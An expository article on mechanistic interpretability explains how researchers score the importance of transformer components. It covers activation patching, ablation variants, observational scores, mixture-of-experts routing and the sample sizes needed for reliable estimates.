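# Estimating which model components matter: averaging over sampled inputs and causal intervention

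## What does it mean to say that a component matters?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Large networks have too many parts to study them all, and case studies have repeatedly traced a given behaviour to a small fraction of them. Much of the work therefore begins with localisation, which means scoring each part by how much it matters to the behaviour. Researchers then study the highest-scoring parts closely. Some scores summarise what the parts compute while the network runs normally. Others measure how the output changes when a researcher alters a part.

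### A model, a sentence and a number

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a series of additions. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, each attention head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it and adds the result to the stream. A feed-forward network then adds its own contribution, which combines the values of many single units, called neurons. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the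 logits into probabilities.

A component is any part of the model that a researcher chooses to score. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the network as a graph whose nodes are typically attention heads or whole feed-forward blocks and whose edges represent the flow of information between two nodes. A component can also be larger, such as a full layer, or smaller, such as a single neuron or one head at one token position. A component's activation is the value or vector it computes on a particular input. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers have selected as responsible for a behaviour.

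The field's most common test case is a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

To score components on this task, a researcher needs an output measure, a single number that represents the behaviour. Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of d means the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, over 100,000 generated sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the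 difference, so the measure captures how the model chooses between the names but doesn't capture, for example, what makes it predict a name at all.

### One patch, step by step

One of the 144 heads matters, in the usual counterfactual sense, if the logit difference would have been different had the head computed something else. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace this idea to causal mediation analysis, a body of statistical theory that Vig and colleagues applied to the neurons and heads of language models in 2020. In that theory, the change in the output measure is the component's indirect effect.

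Activation patching uses a prompt pair, made up of a clean prompt that shows the behaviour and a reference prompt that supplies the replacement activations. For the sentence about Mary and John, a suitable reference prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but neither Mary nor John appears twice, so the sentence gives no reason to prefer one of them. The procedure below uses numbers invented for illustration.

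1. Run the model on the reference prompt and save the output of every head. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 0.2.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. The logit difference is 3.4.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved in step 1. Everything before that head stays as it was, and everything after it recomputes from the altered residual stream. The logit difference is now 2.8.
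4. Subtract the clean result from the patched one: 2.8 − 3.4 = −0.6. This is the head's patching effect on this prompt pair.

We then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next head. Intervening on a second head might leave the difference at 3.4, an effect of zero. Intervening on a third might raise it to 4.1, an effect of +0.7, which means that this head lowers the preference for the right name in the normal run. GPT-2 small has such heads, which Wang and colleagues named Negative Name Mover Heads.

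Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the patching effect of a component n as

I(n; x_clean, x_noise) = L(M(x_clean | do(n ← n(x_noise)))) − L(M(x_clean)).

M is the model, L is the output measure, and n(x_noise) is the activation of n on the reference prompt. The do(…) notation, from the theory of causality, marks a value that the experimenter has set directly. The first term is the patched run of step 3 and the second is the clean run of step 2. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so that a positive effect means the component helps.

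Under this formula, a patching effect depends on the difference between the two prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, the patch replaces a value with itself and the effect is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on that component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of pairing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching can find the components that handle the difference between the two politicians, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for one. Likewise, the pair about Mary, John and Alice exposes components that depend on a name occurring twice, and a reference prompt with the two names exchanged throughout would expose different ones.

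A component's measured effect also depends on the model's other components running as usual. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) still describes patching as a central tool of the field, but points out that a head that shifts the logit difference by 0.5 when patched alone may not shift it by the same amount once an earlier head has changed.

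### From one pair to a score

Nobody is interested in Mary and John for their own sake. The behaviour under study is the completion of sentences of this type, and a score for a head should hold across them. Kramár and colleagues therefore assume an input distribution D, a set of prompt pairs with their probabilities, and average the effect over it:

I(n) = E[I(n; x_clean, x_noise)], with the pair (x_clean, x_noise) drawn from D,

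c(n) = |I(n)|.

The quantity c(n) is the component's causal importance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that D contains three equally likely pairs, on which a head has effects of −0.6, −0.9 and −0.3. The average is −0.6, so the causal importance is 0.6. Taking the absolute value puts helpful and harmful components on one scale, which suits a search for components with large effects in either direction. Since the absolute value is taken after averaging, positive and negative effects on different pairs can cancel.

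### Other ways to remove a component

Patching from a matched prompt is one form of ablation, the general term for removing a component's contribution. The variants differ in what replaces that contribution.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value inside a network, and later components may depend on the activation having roughly its usual size. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

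Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, and averaging over those would have preserved that fact, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

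Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another actual prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term when the other prompt is an independent random draw, and uses "counterfactual ablation" when the other prompt is deliberately matched. Many authors call both resampling. The patch in the worked example uses a matched prompt.

Kramár and colleagues note that the formula for I(n; x_clean, x_noise) excludes zero and mean ablation, because it covers only replacements that some real prompt produces. Mueller and colleagues describe matched pairs as precise but incomplete, because they reveal the components that respond to one contrast and tend to miss others that the task also needs. Zero and mean ablation need no matched prompts and find more components, including some that have little to do with the behaviour. In their example, ablating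 a neuron that detects the word "dog" may hurt the model's choice between "is" and "are" after that word, but a researcher would learn nothing general about grammatical agreement from that neuron.

### Noising and denoising

A patch can go in either direction between the two prompts. The worked example uses noising, in which the model runs on the clean prompt but one component receives its activation from the reference prompt. In denoising, the model runs on the reference prompt but one component receives its activation from the clean prompt, and the researcher measures how much of the behaviour returns.

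Denoising scores often use a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) defines the score as the gain in logit difference divided by the gap in logit difference between the clean and reference runs. With the earlier invented values, the gap is 3.4 − 0.2 = 3.2. If restoring a head raises the logit difference on the reference prompt from 0.2 to 1.0, the head's score is 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25.

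The results of noising and denoising often differ by more than their sign. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose the model produces the right answer only when components A and B both have their clean activations. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising detects both. Denoising only one of them does not restore the behaviour, because the other still has its reference activation. If either A or B is enough on its own, denoising detects both, but noising one at a time detects neither, because the other is still enough to produce the right answer.

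Real heads show the gap too. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effects of noising and denoising every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs from the indirect object task. One of them, head 9 in layer 9, copies the right name to the output. Noising it lowered the logit difference by 0.294 on average, while denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, nearly nine times as much. It ranked first of the 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. The two figures measure different effects of the same head, so anyone who reports that a head "matters" has to specify which effect they measured. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call noising the current default, and the definition of c(n) given earlier also uses noising.

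### What researchers measure and what they sample

Averaging and intervening are compatible methods. Some scores are averages over ordinary runs, while patching scores are averages over the effects of interventions. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, which gives far more combinations than anyone would run. They patched on many random samples and reported the average change. Zhang and Nanda averaged their results for the same task over 500 prompts.

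*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) explicitly distinguishes a component's patching effect on one prompt pair from its expected effect over the whole distribution. Researchers can compute the effect on one pair exactly by running the model twice and subtracting. The score they want is the expected effect, which they can rarely compute, so they estimate it with the mean over a finite sample of pairs. This estimate varies somewhat from sample to sample. Researchers can avoid sampling only when the distribution is small enough to test every pair. Kramár and colleagues did this in one test by cutting the indirect object task down to six names, which left 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 prompt pairs.

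Two separate choices define any estimate, and the first is what the researcher measures on each input. Measuring an undisturbed run gives an observational score, such as the amount that a head's output adds directly to the logit of "Mary". The researcher can also measure an altered run, as in patching, or a gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure would change if an activation moved slightly. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the patching effects of all components at once.

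Researchers also choose what to sample. They usually sample inputs, either single prompts or prompt pairs, but they can also sample sets of components. In subset sampling, each run patches a random set of components on a random prompt pair, and the researcher infers each component's effect from many such runs.

| Estimate | Measured on each input | Sampled | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
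| Observational score | Activations in an undisturbed run | Prompts | What the component computes or contributes in normal operation |
| Exhaustive activation patching | The change in output when one component is patched, for every component in turn | Prompt pairs | The average patching effect |
| Subset sampling | The change in output when a random set of components is patched | Prompt pairs and sets of components | The average patching effect, provided that effects roughly add up |
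| Attribution patching | A gradient and the difference between two activations | Prompt pairs | A linear approximation to the patching effects |

The two choices lead to different kinds of error. Running more prompts reduces sampling error, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between what the researcher measures and what the score is supposed to mean. A million runs without intervention can give a very precise estimate of how much a head adds to the logit of "Mary", but they don't show how the rest of the model responds when that head is altered. A single patch measures that response directly and without approximation, but only for one sentence about Mary and John, so the result may not hold for other prompts.

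## Can averages over undisturbed runs show which components matter?

Observational scores take little compute. A single forward pass computes every activation in the network, so a researcher can score all the components together by running the model once on each prompt and keeping a running average for each component. Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 altered runs for each prompt pair. It also needs a matching reference prompt, which isn't available for every task. If averages over ordinary runs ranked components in the same order as patching does, there would be little reason to intervene.

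### What each score measures

Most of these scores take one measurement per input and then average it.

| Score | Measured on each input |
|---|---|
| Mean activation size | The absolute value of a neuron's activation, or the length of a head's output vector |
| Firing frequency | Whether the neuron's activation is above zero |
| Attention weight | The share of a head's attention that goes to a given token |
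| Activation times weight norm | The activation's size, multiplied by the length of the weight vector through which the neuron writes its output |
| Routing frequency | Whether the model chose this expert for this token |
| Class selectivity | The activation, with a separate average for each class of input |
| Direct logit contribution | The amount that the component's own output adds to a logit or logit difference |

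Activation times weight norm is a common measure in pruning, the practice of deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. It gives the size of the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output weight vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 6.

Routing frequency applies to mixture-of-experts models. These replace a feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. An expert with a routing frequency of 0.1 runs on one token in ten.

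Class selectivity has its roots in neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

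The direct logit contribution relies on the fact that the final residual vector is a sum of component outputs. For the sentences about Mary and John, the contribution of component k is

c_k · d, with d = (w / σ) ⊙ (u_Mary − u_John).

Here c_k is the vector that the component adds at the last token position, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors that the output matrix uses to compute the two logits. The factor w/σ accounts for a normalisation step just before the output matrix, where w is a learned scale for each coordinate and σ is the spread of the values in the final residual vector. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat σ as a constant, so the contributions of all components, together with the input embedding and any fixed biases, add up to the logit difference. For example, a head might contribute 1.2 of a logit difference of 3.4.

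### Two counterexamples

This example compares two neurons in a toy model that runs on two prompts. The first, the unread neuron, has activations of 40 and 60 on the two prompts. Its output weights have length 1, but they point in a direction that no later component and no logit depends on. The second, the constant neuron, has an activation of 0.1 on both prompts. Its output weights have length 50 and point in the direction that raises the logit difference, so it always adds 5 to that difference. The rest of the model contributes −3 on one prompt and −1 on the other. The logit differences are therefore 2 and 4, and the model picks the right name both times.

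| | Unread neuron | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation size | 50 | 0.1 |
| Firing frequency | 100% | 100% |
| Class selectivity, with each prompt as a class | 0.2 | 0 |
| Activation times weight norm | 50 | 5 |
| Direct logit contribution | 0 | 5 |
| Effect of zero ablation | 0 | −5 |
| Effect of mean ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of patching from the other prompt | 0 | 0 |

Mean activation size, selectivity and activation times weight norm all rank the unread neuron above the constant neuron, although removing the unread neuron changes nothing. Setting the constant neuron to zero changes the logit differences to −3 and −1, so the model picks the wrong name on both prompts. Only zero ablation reveals this effect, because mean ablation and patching between these two prompts leave the constant neuron's activation at 0.1.

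The direct logit contribution is correct for both neurons here, but only because the constant neuron writes directly to the output. Suppose the constant neuron instead feeds a later neuron, which adds 5 to the logit difference only when it receives that input. The constant neuron then has a direct contribution of 0, but zero-ablating it still lowers the logit difference by 5.

Attention weights in real models provide an example close to the unread neuron. Heads often put a large share of their attention on the start-of-text marker, even though that position adds almost nothing to their output. Chen and colleagues traced predictions back to input tokens in GPT-2 small. When they split each head's credit among positions according to attention weight alone, the start marker ranked as the most important token on 32% of prompts from the indirect object task. It never ranked first when they split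 the credit according to what each position added to the head's output.

### Selective units and informative neurons

Many researchers had looked for units that respond to one class or concept, assuming that such units are important. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption on three image classifiers. They computed each unit's selectivity on the test images, then fixed each unit at zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in test loss. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, which is the set of outputs of one filter across the image.

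In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of ablation was 0.095, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. Selective feature maps were also no more important than others in the larger ImageNet network. Selectivity doesn't capture small amounts of information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does, and found similar results.

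The choice to clamp to zero affects how these numbers should be interpreted. In the CIFAR-10 networks, clamping feature maps to their mean did more damage than clamping them to zero, the opposite of what happens to the constant neuron in the toy model.

Later work disputed how much the result proves. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating one unit can be misleading when other units carry the same information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single units in 2018, but that their results from removing many units together suggested selectivity helps a little. Ablating units in a trained network also can't show whether selective units were useful during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that they are important during the first epochs.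 The original experiment is therefore good evidence that selectivity doesn't predict the effect of removing one unit from a trained network, but much weaker evidence that networks have no use for selective units.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ran a similar comparison on five recent Qwen and Gemma language models. The prompts contained a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them. They used ablation to select between one and nine heads per model, then ranked the individual dimensions of those heads' outputs, which they call neurons, in two ways. The first ranking involved no intervention and used information gain, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt calls for network information or is an ordinary arithmetic question. The second used the drop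 in the log-probability of the correct answer after zeroing the neuron.

The most informative neuron was also the one with the largest effect in one of the five models. In three others, the two neurons were different but in the same head, and in the last they were in different heads. Agreement on the head was guaranteed for Qwen3-8B, where only one head was left to choose from. Comparing only the top neuron is also a strict test, because two neurons with nearly equal effects can easily swap ranks. Still, a researcher who studied only the most informative neuron in each model would usually have missed the one with the largest effect.

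A component can carry information that the model hardly uses for the behaviour in question. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found neurons that track the abstract structure of an everyday reasoning problem and neurons that track its specific content, such as whether the object to the north is a painting or Chicago. Perturbing the neurons showed that the content-tracking ones were disproportionately responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's.

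### How often the router picks an expert

Mixture-of-experts models offer a practical test, because engineers already use routing statistics to decide which experts to delete. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined four such scores: routing frequency, the average size of an expert's output, its average routing weight when chosen, and the standard deviation of its activation. They examined each score in five layers of each of three open models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), giving 60 combinations of score and layer.

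For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position they used the score to rank the experts that the router had chosen, zeroed the top-ranked one and measured the rise in the loss on the next token. They then restored it and did the same with the bottom-ranked one. If a score reflects how much experts matter, removing the top-ranked expert should raise the loss more. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

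Every d was below 0.23. None of the 60 combinations met their criterion, which required a significant t-test after correction for the number of tests and a consistent result from the rank-based Wilcoxon test. To check that the experiment could detect an effect, they repeated it with the router's weight for the specific token. This gave d = 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer (t-test p = 0.0013), which they count as a genuine signal.

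That check is less convincing than it sounds, because the Wilcoxon p-value for the same result is 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01. The researchers dismissed a nearly identical effect for one of the observational scores, d = 0.222, because its Wilcoxon test fell short. The average size of an expert's output also had an effect in the expected direction in 14 of its 15 tests, with a mean d of about 0.06, compared with about 0.03 for routing frequency. A very weak relation seems more likely than none, although it would hardly help in choosing an expert to delete.

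In most layers, removing experts barely changed the loss, so there was little for any score to predict. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts at once, the mean loss rose by at most 0.083 nats in the early and middle layers they tested, which corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct token by about 0.92. In the last layer, the mean rise was 0.431 nats, or a factor of about 0.65. The median rise there was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats at each of the worst 5% of positions. Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning by routing statistics has worked because nearly any choice of experts to remove is harmless in the redundant layers.

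Their test leaves out one respect in which frequency does matter. Zeroing an expert at a token where the router didn't choose it has no effect, so its average effect over all tokens is

average effect = routing frequency × average effect when chosen.

Engmann and colleagues compared only experts that were active on the same token, so their results concern the second factor, the effect per use. Suppose the router picks one expert on 20% of tokens, where removing it raises the loss by 0.01 nats, and another on 1% of tokens, where removing it raises the loss by 1 nat. Averaged over all tokens, the increases are 0.002 and 0.01 nats, so the rarely used expert matters five times as much. Ranking experts by frequency would give the right order only if the effect per use varied less than the frequency does.

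How often a model uses its important components can vary widely. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) describes "super experts", a handful of experts that occasionally produce extreme outputs. Earlier work found that removing them makes a Qwen model collapse. Qwen's router sends these experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times the share of tokens they would get if it spread tokens evenly, and pruning the least-used experts removes all of them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, the two super experts receive about three times an even share, and the same rule never removes both. The least-used half of each layer handles only 2 to 13% of the routing on average, but whether the model still works without it depends on a few experts that may be in that half.

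Other results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite are consistent with this. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), several experts were active on more than 10% of tokens in a set of mathematics problems and a long tail on fewer than 2%, but pruning experiments showed that frequency alone was an unreliable sign of importance. *Ban&Pick* (2025) added experts instead of removing them, using the chat version of the model. It forced the model to use each of the three most frequently chosen experts in each layer in addition to the router's own picks. Three of these experts together raised accuracy on a commonsense reasoning test from 71.67% to 74.39%, while most of the others had a negligible effect. Chance probably accounts for part of the gain, since the search covered dozens of experts and used the same test to find the best ones.

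### Scores that include what later components read

A score that ignores the weights of later components is misleading for the unread neuron, but a researcher can include those weights without intervening. Chen and colleagues score how strongly a component k feeds into each later part. For a later attention head, the score is the standard deviation, across token positions, of k's contribution to the head's raw attention scores. Only the variation counts because adding the same amount at every position would not change where the head attends. For a later feed-forward block, the score is the length of c_k W_up, where W_up is the block's matrix of input weights. They sum the scores over all later heads, or over all later feed-forward blocks, using 1,000 sentences of ordinary text.

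To test the scores, they cut a component's connection to later layers by subtracting its output from what either all later attention layers or all later feed-forward blocks received. They then measured the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. They did this for 156 components in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Within layers, the average rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity was 0.86 for attention connections and 0.90 for feed-forward connections. In four smaller models of the same family, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96.

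This is by far the best result for a score that needs no intervention, but the experiment's design favoured the score. The knockout removed exactly the connection that the score measures and left the component's other effects in place. Chen and colleagues also picked five components per layer to cover the whole range of scores, and ordering five components with widely spaced scores is easier than ordering all of them. Perplexity on ordinary text also measures how much a component matters to the model in general, which may differ from how much it matters to one behaviour.

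The indirect object task shows that difference. Chen and colleagues used the same connections to trace credit backwards through GPT-2 small, starting from heads that Wang and colleagues had already placed in the circuit. Heads in layer 0, the first layer, received much of the credit. To check whether these heads had anything to do with the task, they traced credit again on matched sentences in which no name occurs twice. Head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated names, supplied 4.39% of the credit for the heads that suppress the repeated name, but only 0.21% when no name was repeated. The share from head 1 in layer 0 rose from 10.82% to 14.65%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layer-0 heads act much like a bias term, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present, which makes them a real counterpart to the constant neuron.

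Comparing two sets of ordinary runs therefore filters out many components that are merely always active, but it can also filter out some that matter. Wang and colleagues had used interventions to count head 1 in layer 0 among the detectors of repeated names, but its credit does not show this role.

Direct contributions did less well in a test on a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) multiplied each head's direct logit contribution by the head's share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the total. They then ablated the six highest-scoring heads together. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, started at about 0.91. It fell by 0.014 when they chose the heads using correctly detected attacks, and by 0.009 when they used correctly passed harmless prompts.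 When they chose heads by only one factor of the score, F1 fell by between 0.007 and 0.015. They suspect that other heads compensate. Without a comparison against six random heads, it is hard to say how much of this small drop came from choosing heads by score. A plain average over all the harmless prompts would also largely cancel out the contributions of one head in the last layer, which had both the largest average push towards "injection" and the largest towards "benign", depending on the prompt.

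Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, report a similar-looking comparison, but their score is partly causal. They trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict steps in short computer-checked proofs. Their routing score counts how many of a circuit's connections pass through each head. The extraction method chose the circuit because it preserved the model's predictions when everything else was ablated, so the score already depends on the results of interventions.

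For each of nine tasks, the ten heads with the highest routing scores were compared with the 100 heads whose individual ablation changed the loss most. In the ordinary dense model, 31 of the 90 selections were among those 100, whereas random selection from the 1,024 heads would give about 8.8. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, the figure was 46 of 90. The scores clearly did better than chance, but about two thirds of the selections in the dense model were outside the top 100. The selected heads also cluster in certain layers, so a fairer baseline might be higher than 8.8. Many heads have exactly the same score, so which ones make the top ten depends on the order in which the program lists them.

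### When an average can stand in for an intervention

The formula for direct contributions gives one case in which an observational score must be right. The logit difference is the sum of c_k · d over all components. Setting component k to zero removes its own term and may also change the terms of later components:

effect of zero ablation = −c_k · d + changes in the contributions of later components.

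If a head in the last layer barely affects the output of the final feed-forward block, the second part is close to zero. The direct contribution then gives the effect of zero ablation almost exactly, apart from the small change in σ. Averaging over prompts adds no further error, because the average contribution is the average effect.

Patching replaces the component's output with its output on a reference prompt. With σ held fixed, this changes the component's own term by (c_k,ref − c_k,clean) · d, so that change is the score to compare with the patching effect. A researcher can compute it from two ordinary runs. For the constant neuron, both are zero, whereas the plain contribution is 5. An observational score can therefore look wrong only because someone compared it with the wrong kind of ablation.

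Activation size, firing frequency, selectivity and routing frequency have no such guarantee under any kind of ablation. Changing the weights that connect a neuron's output to later components doesn't change the neuron's activations on any input, so these scores stay the same, but the effect of removing the neuron can go from nothing to very large. The scores indicate which components matter only where they happen to correlate with the effect of removal, and a researcher has to establish that by intervening on at least some components.

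Scores that include the weights of later components avoid this problem, but they can't show whether another head would take over if this one were removed. Direct contributions also barely register components that work through others. In the indirect object task, the heads that detect the repeated name send a signal to heads that suppress that name, and those redirect the heads that copy a name to the output. A researcher who kept only the heads with the largest direct contributions would find the copying heads but could easily discard the ones that detect the repetition.

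## How does the cost grow as more inputs are covered?

Exhaustive patching needs an altered run for each component on each prompt pair, so the number of altered runs is the number of components times the number of pairs.

### Counting the runs

Each pair of prompts needs one patched run per component and one ordinary run on each prompt, so K components and m pairs need m × (K + 2) runs. Patching the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs takes 144,000 patched runs and 2,000 ordinary ones.

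K depends on how finely the researcher divides the model.

| What the researcher scores | Components | Patched runs for 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward blocks, GPT-2 small | 24 | 24,000 |
| Heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 144,000 |
| Heads at each position of a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small | 2,160 | 2.2 million |
| Connections, GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 32 million |
| Neurons, GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 37 million |
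| Neurons at each position of a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla 70B | 2.7 billion | 2.7 trillion |

The last row uses Kramár and colleagues' component count for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two components. If each patched run took a hundredth of a second, testing every component would take about ten months for one prompt pair and about 850 years for 1,000 pairs.

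The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In GPT-2 small, each attention head has query, key and value inputs. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. Each of these inputs can receive information from the token embedding and every component in earlier layers. Feed-forward blocks can also receive information from the heads in their own layer, and the model's output can receive it from every component. In total, there are 32,491 connections among the embedding, the output, and the 156 heads and feed-forward blocks.

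Méloux and colleagues count 2 × connections × samples runs for exact connection scores, which includes a clean run for every patched run. For 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small, that is 65 million runs. Reusing one clean run for all the connections on a pair saves nearly half of them. Méloux and colleagues still computed exact scores only for GPT-2 small because of the computation required.

Each patched run can also start at the layer of the patched component, since nothing before it changes. This halves the computation on average, but the total is still proportional to K × m. Subset sampling avoids the factor K by patching many components in one run. Attribution patching avoids it by estimating the effects of all components together, using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. Kramár and colleagues propose using such an estimate to choose candidates for exact patching. Patching the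 1,000 most promising neurons on 1,000 pairs takes a million runs, whether the model has a million neurons or a billion. With all these methods, the runs still have to cover the prompt pairs.

### An exact average and an estimate of it

Computing a component's causal importance exactly requires running the model on every pair in the input distribution, so the number of runs is proportional to the number of pairs. The six-name version of the indirect object task had 120 pairs. With 100 names, the same sentence template gives 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 pairs, and patching 144 heads on all of them takes about 140 million runs. Adding a choice of 20 places and 20 objects multiplies the number of runs by 400.

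An estimate from a random sample doesn't have this problem. If a researcher draws m pairs independently and averages a component's effects, the typical error of the average is

standard error = s.d. / √m,

where s.d. is the standard deviation of the effect from pair to pair. The size of the distribution doesn't appear in the formula. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.02 and 10,000 pairs give 0.002, and this holds for a distribution of a million pairs or a trillion. Opinion polls work the same way: 1,000 voters give about the same precision in a large country as in a small one.

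The size of the distribution matters only when the sample includes much of it. If a researcher draws m different pairs out of M, the usual standard error is multiplied by √((M − m)/(M − 1)). Testing 100 of the 120 pairs in the six-name task reduces it to 41% of its usual value, and testing all 120 reduces it to zero. Testing 1,000 of the 970,200 pairs reduces it by only 0.05%.

Covering more kinds of input can still require more pairs, because the effects can vary more. Suppose a head has an average effect of −0.6 on one sentence template and −0.2 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. Over an equal mixture of the two, the variance is 0.04 from differences within templates plus 0.04 from the difference between them. This is twice the variance within one template, so the researcher needs twice as many random pairs for the same precision. Taking equal numbers from each template,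 instead of leaving the split to chance, removes the extra variance.

This only works for known templates. Suppose the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher wants to know how the head behaves on sentences of this type in general. If Wang and colleagues' 15 templates count as a random sample of possible ones, the standard error can't fall below 0.2/√15, or about 0.05, even with a million sentences. Adding names and objects makes the estimate more precise for those 15 templates, but gives little information about other templates.

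### How many pairs does a comparison need?

Researchers usually want to know which of two components matters more. Suppose their true average effects are 0.02 apart and both have a standard deviation of 0.2 from pair to pair. If the researcher tests each component on its own independent sample of m pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 × √(2/m). For a gap of 0.02 to be significant at the 95% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

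m = 2 × (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 770 pairs for each component.

With 770 pairs each, the sample will put the two components in the right order about 97.5% of the time. However, the measured gap will vary around 0.02, so the difference will be statistically significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance of significance, the researcher needs about 1,570 pairs each. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many pairs, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

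Testing both components on the same pairs often greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. Some prompts give large effects for many components at once, and this shared variation cancels when one component's effect is subtracted from the other's. If the two effects have a correlation of ρ across pairs, the required number becomes 770 × (1 − ρ), which is about 385 at ρ = 0.5 and 154 at ρ = 0.8. Exhaustive patching already has this benefit because it tests every component on every pair. A negative correlation raises the required number, to about 1,150 at ρ = −0.5. The correlation might be negative for two heads that do the same job on different sentences.

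The spread of 0.2 is an assumption. As a rough guide, the exact connection scores that Méloux and colleagues computed in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation of about half the mean. At that ratio, averaging over 100 pairs would give a standard error of 5% of the connection's average effect. That is easily enough precision to show that the effect isn't zero, but not enough to rank the connection above another whose effect is 3% smaller.

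### Ranking many components

Ranking 144 heads requires 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 comparisons. If all the heads were equally important, testing each comparison at the 95% level would produce about 515 false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction is a simple but cautious remedy that divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of comparisons. This raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.57, and the number of pairs required from 770 to about 4,200. Ranking all 32,491 connections would require about 8,400 pairs. The number of pairs required therefore grows fairly slowly with the number of comparisons.

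The size of the gaps between components' effects matters more. If 100 components have effects spaced evenly between 0 and 1, neighbours are about 0.01 apart. With 10,000 components in the same range, they are about 0.0001 apart. Separating neighbours then takes 10,000 times as many input pairs, and each pair needs 100 times as many patched runs, so the total number of runs is a million times higher. This alone makes a complete ranking of the neurons in a large model infeasible.

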